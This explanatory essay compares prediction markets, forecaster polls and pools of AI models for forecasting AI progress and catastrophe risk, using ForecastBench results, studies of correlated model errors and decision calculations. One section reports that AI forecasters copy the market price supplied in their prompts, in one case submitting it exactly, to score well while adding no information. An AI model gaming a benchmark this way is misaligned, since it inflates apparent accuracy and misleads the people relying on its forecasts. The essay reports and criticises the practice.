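In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 on ForecastBench, where lower is better, and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.081. The Forecasting Research Institute projected that the two would meet in about November 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by the summer of 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system, which pools several models, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The p-value for the hypothesis that Cassi and the superforecasters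 are equally accurate was 0.41, and the values for the other two companies were between 0.14 and 0.16. These p-values are too high to establish a difference in accuracy, but they don't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* repeats the complaint that the human score is frozen. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's randomized trials showed that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment also complains that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data questions. The institute had already warned that its statistical extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. That round would update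 the baseline, but it would not address the point about teams unless the design also changed.

Good Judgment's other evidence is out of date. It points out that Metaculus's professionals beat the bots in every quarterly comparison, but the last of those covered the second quarter of 2025. By November 2026, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters had equalled or beaten top human performance both on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots.

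### Copying the market price

Entrants on the tournament leaderboard are given the market price when they answer a market question. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with the market, using 423,396 resolved forecasts. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests, which would otherwise make a few entries look better by chance. Cassi and the superforecaster median came close, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's, and both would pass an uncorrected test. Dominus thinks it fair to read those two results uncorrected, because other people had named both forecasters beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's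 standard of comparison from the start, but less so for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it already led on many of the same questions.

The test was also harder because entrants saw a price ten days older than the one Dominus compared them with. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the older one. On ForecastBench's published index, where higher is better and always answering 50% earns 50 points, copying the older price would earn 70.9. Of 273 leaderboard entries, 69 score above that, though some of them were probably lucky. The benchmark's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it.

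An AI forecaster that copies a market price can score well while adding nothing to a pool that already contains the price. Suppose the market says 36% and one independent forecaster says 60%, for an average of 48%. Adding eight AI systems that copy the market lowers the average to 38.4% without adding any information. Reputation weighting would make this worse, because the copiers have better records than most entrants. Copying helps only a pool that lacks the price, and then a single copy is enough. On a question about extinction, copying would also bring whatever distorts the market price into the pool.

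How much AI forecasts add to the market price is still in dispute. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by a group that develops forecasting systems, compared predictions based on the price alone with predictions that combined the price and a forecast. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, adding a model's forecast raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1% in relative terms. Adding a superforecaster's forecast raised it by about 9%, but only one round had human forecasts. Most of the models had no search tools, and the few research systems that outsiders submitted did somewhat better.

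*AIA Forecaster* gives a more favourable result for a system that can search. On a set of heavily traded markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111, but a combination with about a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106. A forecaster that is worse than the market can therefore still improve a pool, provided its errors differ from the market's.

### Errors that models share

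In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions and calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome. The errors of any two models correlated at 0.77 on average. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from an earlier study, and subtracting the outcome raises the correlation because the same chance variation enters every model's error. If every question had a true probability of 50%, two forecasters who independently missed it by about ten points would have errors that correlate at 0.96.

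The figure still shows how little averaging can do. With a shared average error *b* added, the earlier formula for correlated errors gives the mean of *k* forecasts an expected squared error of

$$b^2+\sigma^2\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right].$$

By the same measure, the runs in *AIA Forecaster* correlate at about 0.96. The table shows the share of the error variance $\sigma^2$ that remains after pooling.

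| Pool | 3 forecasts | 10 forecasts | 100 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors ($\rho$ = 0) | 33% | 10% | 1% |
| Different models ($\rho$ = 0.77) | 85% | 79% | 77% |
| Runs of one model ($\rho$ = 0.96) | 97% | 96% | 96% |

Some of what remains is chance that no forecaster could remove, but the term *b* is a real mistake that pooling does not reduce. All three of Spiro's models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, so their average overestimated it by 11. Extra runs make such a pool look more precise without correcting this error. If runs have a standard deviation of 7 points, the mean of a hundred has a standard error of 0.7 points but can still be 11 points too high.

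Spiro suggests that the models make similar errors because they learned from much the same internet text and their developers refined them in similar ways, but the data cannot test this. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer on standard tests and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

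Mixing models helps more than repeating one. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, using 113 questions from Metaculus's bot tournament. The best combination used four of the models. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100, although Grok was only the third most accurate model alone. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because each could replace the other. The researchers chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it, so the gain is probably overstated.

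A mixed pool can still be less accurate than its best member. In a tournament on the prospects of new business ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that a pool of 20 models ranked the ventures less accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Giving each model different evidence may work better than adding models. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that models given different evidence avoid herding and make more substantial revisions when they discuss a question.

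### Extremizing a pool of models

Extremizing assumes that forecasters hold separate evidence. Satopää and Ungar show that it is likely to help when the best-informed forecaster knows much less than the group. Ten runs of one model share their training and often their search results, so together they have hardly more information than any single run. If ten forecasters share 95% of their information, the partial information model gives an extremizing factor of about 1.05, which is almost no change.

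Some AI forecasts also need stretching because the model hedges, for example by giving 70% to events that happen 80% of the time. A single run of such a model would need the same correction as a pool. Developers usually apply Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by a factor and may add a constant. In *AIA Forecaster* this step brought the pooled forecast level with the superforecasters, while Yuan and colleagues found that it worsened single runs of GPT-5.1 by 1.7%. The factor therefore has to come from the same system's record on resolved questions, not from the number of runs.

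Models can also be overconfident. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models, without web search, about 94 Manifold questions that resolved after their training had ended. The mean of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, the median 0.343, and the average of log-odds did worse than either. Forecasting 50% on every question would have scored 0.25. The mean probably did best because it stayed closest to 50%, and extremizing it would have made its score worse. Douven also fitted weights to earlier questions, favouring models whose errors were unlike the others'. These weights brought the score to 0.241, only slightly better than always forecasting 50%.

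### When the subject is AI

In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave about a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. An AI solved one in September. Averaging the human and AI forecasts would not have helped, since both were near 5%. Extremizing by a factor of 2 away from 50% would have lowered the forecast to 0.3%.

The agreement between people and machines was probably weak confirmation in any case. Spiro compared the models' bias in five subject areas with that of Metaculus forecasters before ChatGPT and found a correlation of 0.87. Five areas is a very small sample, but one would expect a high correlation if the models had learned human habits of judgement from their training text.

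Todd lists other forecasts that fell short, including his own.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Todd: AI solves a major open mathematics problem by December 2027 | 7% chance | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
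| The scenario *AI 2027*: annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Most forecasters: work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as tiny, although on a steady logarithmic trend it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

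Some experts whom Alexander consulted deny that forecasting AI poses any special problem, and they have a fair case. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and people remember the ones that happen and forget the rest. If the results for benchmark scores, revenue and mathematics all depended on whether one fast trend continued, a single wrong judgement produced most of the misses. Not every forecast was too slow, either. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and events have moved at only 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

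Yet forecasts of what AI can do have erred in the same direction since at least the 2022 tournament, across different groups and questions. This looks like a shared error, the *b* in the formula above. Forecasters may have corrected it since, as Todd did, so raising every new forecast by the size of the old error could overcorrect.

### Bots in published forecasts

By default, Metaculus leaves bots out of the Community Prediction. It has a strong reason to, because recent forecasts get more weight and 85 bots that updated every night would control the published date for general AI. If they all ran on two or three underlying models, the date would mostly reflect those models' shared errors.

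Prediction markets have no such filter, and one founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

AI can still influence the Community Prediction when bots are left out, because human forecasters can consult the same models. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the release of ChatGPT. The crowd moved towards the forecasts the models would have given, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth as events unfolded. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and it ended before today's far better models were available.

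## Which mechanism suits which decision

Anyone who wants a forecast of AI progress or AI risk has to choose between a market, a poll of forecasters and a pool of AI models, and then decide how to use the forecast. Researchers have compared markets and polls on the same questions several times. Neither method does better in every comparison, and almost none of the questions concern AI.

### Markets against polls

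In a prediction poll such as Metaculus, people state probabilities instead of trading. The largest experiment comparing polls with markets was part of the Good Judgment Project. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or a poll and collected forecasts of 261 geopolitical events (*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, 2017). Some poll members worked alone and others in teams of up to 15. Each of the two seasons lasted ten months, and the researchers left out the superforecasters (Penn Today, *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*).

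In both seasons the market price was more accurate than the simple mean of the poll's forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and proven forecasters and recalibrated the result to correct for the errors of past forecasts. Atanasov says in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that polls cut errors by 10% to 20%. Their advantage was largest at the start of long questions. However, *Research Summary Prediction Polling* notes that none of the traders worked in teams or bet real money. Some of the gain may therefore have come from teamwork, and Atanasov himself says that real money and thousands of traders might have helped the market.

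In a later study, *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2019), Dana, Atanasov and colleagues asked 535 volunteers to state their probability each time they placed an order in a market on 113 geopolitical questions. The table gives Brier scores on the usual scale from 0 to 1, while the paper uses a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple mean of stated beliefs | 0.1415 |
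| Mean of the most recent 20% | 0.1245 |
| The same, weighted by track record | 0.1085 |
| The same, extremized | 0.1050 |
| Market price | 0.1135 |
| Average of the price and the extremized beliefs | 0.1050 |

Dropping old forecasts and weighting by track record produced nearly all of the improvement, and extremizing added little. The full formula's lead over the market price could be due to chance. Averaging the formula's forecast with the price was significantly better than using the price alone, and beat it on 85% of the questions, so the traders' stated beliefs contained information that the price didn't reflect. But the traders could see the market's prices when they stated those beliefs, so the study doesn't show that a poll would do as well without a market.

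*Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* covers 64 yes-or-no questions that a bot copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Metaculus had an average Brier score of 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, and Metaculus did better on 48 of the questions. The analyst worked for Metaculus, and the bot's operator picked questions that interested him, many of them about the war in Ukraine. Metaculus also had far more forecasters on these questions, and some of the Manifold markets had gone stale. The result mainly shows that a busy poll beats a quiet play-money market, which is still useful to know because many of Manifold's AI markets are quiet.

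A real-money market gave the opposite result and beat the polls. In *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi gave about 300 people €10 each to trade with in each of three rounds in 2023 and 2024. They compared the market's prices with polls on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open that asked similar questions. The market's Brier score was 0.046 and the polls' was 0.073, where lower is better. But six of the 24 pairs of forecasts concern Argentina's 2023 presidential election, and these account for almost 90% of the gap. Without them the scores are nearly tied, at 0.018 and 0.022. The market also overestimated the probability of events by about ten percentage points on average.

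More recent comparisons split in the same way. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Kalshi was more accurate than two poll-based models in every battleground state in the month before the 2024 US presidential election. The exception was Kalshi's markets on individual congressional districts, which ran for only six days and drew little trading. The models use opinion polls, which ask people how they will vote, so the paper did not compare Kalshi with a prediction poll. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 central bank meetings. The superforecasters did better, with an average daily score of 0.135 against Polymarket's 0.159 (lower is better). Karvetski works for Good Judgment, so he has an interest in the result. His 1,756 daily forecasts also amount to far fewer independent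 tests, because forecasts of the same meeting on successive days are nearly the same.

None of these studies reports a separate result for AI questions. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* does, but it has no poll for comparison. Three days after its 464 markets on AI safety opened, their prices had a Brier score 11% better than always forecasting the rate at which such markets resolve yes. Three days before the markets resolved, the score was 66% better. A commenter pointed out that the study had selected markets using facts that nobody could have known at the time of the forecasts, and the author agreed and decided to take the post down. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that young markets on AI safety contain little information.

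Laboratory evidence also favours polls over such markets. In *Prediction markets*, Healy et al. (2010) report that a poll repeated over several rounds beat an ordinary market when information was complex and traders were few. Most markets on AI risk have few traders and a complicated subject.

### Why the methods differ

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, examines where each method's gain in accuracy comes from. It uses four years of Good Judgment Project forecasts on questions that were open for at most 180 days, and divides forecasting error into noise, bias and missing information. Noise is random variation unrelated to the outcome. Bias is a consistent tendency to rate change as too likely or too unlikely. Missing information is relevant facts that the forecast does not reflect.

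For untrained people forecasting 30 days ahead, averaging the probabilities improved the Brier score by about 0.05. Lower noise improved it by 0.07, but extra bias and lost information worsened it by 0.02. Averaging on the probit scale, where random errors do not pull the average towards 50%, avoided nearly all of that loss.

Markets improved all three parts, and in the one season with suitable data their gains were larger than those of any other method that does not need past results. They were especially good at drawing out information that only some people had. With superforecasters, the differences between the statistical methods were small and not significant, so a plain average was good enough. Satopää and his co-authors conclude that superforecasters' remaining disagreements are mostly noise.

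The source of the gains also changed with the time horizon. Close to the outcome, some forecasters have seen news that others have missed, and a good method can combine what they know. Further out, people are about equally ignorant, so most of the gain comes from reducing noise and bias. This suggests that a market's main strength, combining what different people know, would be of little use for a question about 2050. However, the study's forecasts reached only about two months ahead, so applying the pattern to decades is a guess.

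For long-range questions, Satopää and colleagues suggest giving forecasters a base rate first and then averaging their forecasts. That works for wars and elections, but people who forecast AI catastrophe disagree about which past events are comparable, so they would not accept the same base rate. In the same study, a Bayesian method designed to separate noise from private information did worse than a simple probit average when nearly all the forecasters belonged to the same team, because it treated noise as information. The same problem could arise with AI forecasters who have read the same reports.

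### What a funder needs

The accuracy studies treat all errors alike, but a decision may depend on one particular threshold. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a safeguard that would prevent one in ten AI catastrophes, and it estimates that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Each percentage point of risk then adds $1 billion to the safeguard's value, so it is worth buying only if the risk exceeds 1%.

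If the government thinks that any of its forecasters might be right, and gives forecaster *i* the weight $w_i$, the expected net benefit in billions of dollars is

$$\sum_i w_i\,(100\,p_i-1)=100\,\bar p-1,$$

where $\bar p$ is the linear pool. The benefit grows in direct proportion to the probability, so the mean contains everything the government needs. For the five forecasters from the opening example, who gave 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%, the net benefits are −0.99, −0.90, 0, 4 and 29 billion dollars, and their average is 6.2 billion.

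| Rule | Pooled risk | Apparent net benefit | Buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 7.22% | $6.2 billion | Yes |
| Linear pool, half weight for the highest forecaster | 4.69% | $3.7 billion | Yes |
| Median | 1% | 0 | Break-even |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.74% | −$0.3 billion | No |
| The same, extremized by 1.5 away from 50% | 0.064% | −$0.9 billion | No |
| The same, extremized by 1.5 away from 0.1% | 2.0% | $1.0 billion | Yes |
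| Market price, risk-neutral traders with equal budgets | 20% | $19 billion | Yes |

Under the linear pool, the government buys the safeguard even if it ignores the forecaster at 30%, because the other four average 1.5%. If it also ignores the one at 5%, the average falls to 0.4% and it doesn't buy. The purchase therefore depends on whether the government takes at least one of the two most worried forecasters seriously. It can give them less weight than the others, but giving them none means being sure that they are wrong.

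Median pooling gives the same answer as a majority vote among the forecasters on whether the risk is above 1%. Here two would vote yes, two would vote no, and one is exactly at the threshold. The median suits a journalist reporting what a typical researcher thinks, or an institute checking whether typical opinion has changed since last year. It is a poor basis for the purchase, because lowering the highest forecast from 30% to 2% would remove $5.6 billion of the expected benefit without changing the median.

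In the 2022 tournament, the mean forecast of the annual risk of extinction from AI was 22 times the geometric mean, so a government using those forecasts would face the same choice on a larger scale. The mean does not protect against careless or strategic answers. A forecaster who knows that the funder averages probabilities can raise the result by exaggerating, so the funder should ask the people with the highest forecasts to explain them before spending the money.

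### Arithmetic or geometric

Sevilla, who tested extremizing on Metaculus questions, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default for combining forecasts, partly because it beat the median and the mean on those questions. He also argues that it is the only method that makes a group respond to new evidence as a single rational person would.

Suppose the five forecasters all learn of an event that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Each then multiplies their odds by ten. The geometric mean of the new odds gives 6.9%, and so does updating the old pooled forecast of 0.74%. With the linear pool, averaging the five updated forecasts gives 25%, but updating the old mean of 7.2% gives 44%.

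A defender of the linear pool can answer that the event should also change the weights. If the five people hold rival theories, the one at 30% thought such an event much more likely than the others did. By Bayes' rule, that person's weight rises from 20% to 45% once it happens, and the weighted mean of the updated forecasts is 44%, which matches the direct update. The inconsistency comes from keeping equal weights after evidence that favours one theory.

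The mean is also vulnerable to high outliers, and the geometric mean of odds to very low ones. The Metaculus results are Brier scores, so they do not show which weakness matters more for extinction forecasts.

Sevilla, the main advocate of the geometric mean, allows several exceptions to this default. He would use the arithmetic mean for models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions, and the median if there are badly calibrated outliers that he cannot exclude. He would also correct for a known bias in the group, and extremize if its past forecasts were underconfident. The geometric and arithmetic means differ most when estimates span many orders of magnitude. Asked about models of extinction risk with such a spread, he favoured the arithmetic mean, because the possibility of a very bad case dominates the uncertainty, but he would still publish both numbers.

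The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest about AI risk run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation. The essay puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. It breaks the risk into a chain of steps, combines many people's estimates for each step in a simulation, and takes the geometric mean of odds of the results. The arithmetic mean of the same results is 9.7%.

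For example, suppose a risk depends on a chain of two steps, each with a probability of either 3% or 33%, and nobody knows which. The four combinations are equally likely and give total risks of 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 10.9%. The mean is 3.2%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.0%. Bates argues that "means are misleading" in such cases because most combinations carry a low risk. He calculates that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

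That claim is compatible with a mean of 9.7%, and his critics mostly object to the headline figure. In the comments on the forum version of *Dissolving AI Risk*, an FTX Foundation employee, writing in a personal capacity, asked what it could mean to average odds geometrically over possible worlds. The question is hard to answer well. If a third of the possible worlds carry no risk and the rest carry a 50% risk, the geometric mean of odds is zero, although the overall probability of catastrophe is one in three. Another commenter thought the geometric mean a good default for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people. But each simulated result in the essay is a possible state of the world, so the overall probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the risks in those states, weighted by how likely each state is.

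Bates's distribution is still useful to anyone who can find out which of the four combinations is true, because it can be used to calculate how much that knowledge is worth. A single average of either kind is not enough for this calculation. If the government had to decide on its safeguard without knowing which combination was true, buying would bring an expected net benefit of $2.24 billion. If it could find out first, it would buy only at 10.9%, for an expected net benefit of $2.47 billion. It should therefore pay up to $0.23 billion for research that answered the question.

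### If this policy, then what risk

Funders and governments usually want to know how much a policy would change the risk. In 2000 Robin Hanson proposed using markets to judge policies, a system he named futarchy. The simplest version is a conditional market, in which traders bet on an outcome and get their money back if the policy doesn't pass. A second market covers the case without the policy, and the difference between the two prices looks like the policy's effect.

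A conditional prediction market usually doesn't measure a policy's effect, because policies do not pass at random. Alexander gives the example of a market on whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. Voters may choose the Democrats because the economy is already bad, so the market can correctly forecast a bad economy if they win, even if they do nothing to cause it.

The same problem could make a good AI safety law look harmful. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alarming signs of danger from AI appear, and lawmakers are much more likely to act if they do.

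| | Signs of danger (20%) | No signs (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 10% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 6% | 0.6% |

The law cuts the risk by 40% in both situations. Passing it regardless of the signs would lower the overall risk from 2.8% to 1.7%. But accurate conditional markets would show a 4.2% risk if the law passes and 1.5% if it does not, because the law mostly passes when the danger is already high. A government that read these prices as the law's effect would reject it.

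In principle forecasters can correct for this by making a separate estimate for each situation and weighting it by how likely that situation is. Alexander notes that ten yes-or-no background factors would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for people but feasible for AI forecasters. At least one company does something like this, though no study shows how well it works. About a year before Alexander made this point in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute now plans to test them on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Such a test can measure whether an AI system separates causes from correlations, but skill in a game may not carry over to politics.

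Splitting a market into many conditions also leaves each one with few traders. Under the assumptions in the table, the law has only a 24% chance of passing, so a trader who would earn 10% if it passed expects only 2.4%, on money that may stay locked up for years. Interest on positions would offset part of that cost. Manifold's questions on extinction after various earlier events, for example, appeared to have two traders. Asterisk reports that Metaculus has also offered conditional questions, but that forecasters find them technically difficult and the people who might use the answers have not adopted them.

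A poll's organisers do not need to wait for the policy to pass, because they can ask for the risk with and without it. Karger and colleagues did this for COVID-19 policies and used reciprocal scoring to reward the answers. Respondents may still confuse correlation with causation, but they have a chance to estimate the policy's effect correctly, while a conditional market pays traders for predicting the correlation.

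### Matching questions to methods

The evidence is best for AI questions that resolve within about a year, such as benchmark scores or company revenue. For these, a sensible choice is a poll that gives more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good track records. If an active prediction market covers the same question, averaging its price with the poll should help. Any recalibration should be based on earlier AI questions rather than geopolitical ones.

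For forecasts of when general AI will arrive, the wording of the question matters more than the method, but repeated surveys of a fixed panel at least show how opinion changes. A ministry that needs ten years to prepare should look at the chance of arrival within ten years. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean for that chance was nearly twice the median. The ministry should use the mean because its decision resembles the purchase of the safeguard.

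| Question | Method | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term and checkable, such as next year's benchmark scores | Prediction poll weighted by recency and track record, averaged with the price of a busy market | *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*; Dana and colleagues | The questions were geopolitical; a poll and a market can share the same underestimate of AI progress |
| Long-dated, such as the year of general AI | Repeated survey of a fixed panel, with the mean chance of arrival by several fixed years; the median for the typical view | Satopää and colleagues on longer horizons; the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Few outcomes to check against; wording can move the date by decades |
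| Rare catastrophe, such as extinction from AI | Mean of individual probabilities for spending decisions, with the median and the full spread beside it | The expected-benefit calculation; Sevilla's exception for estimates that span orders of magnitude | A few high answers can decide the result; nobody knows how to elicit very small probabilities well |
| Conditional on a policy | Poll that asks for the risk with and without the policy, with reciprocal scoring | Two separate teams ranked COVID-19 policies similarly in the study by Karger and colleagues | Agreement does not prove accuracy, and both teams' forecasts of deaths were too low |
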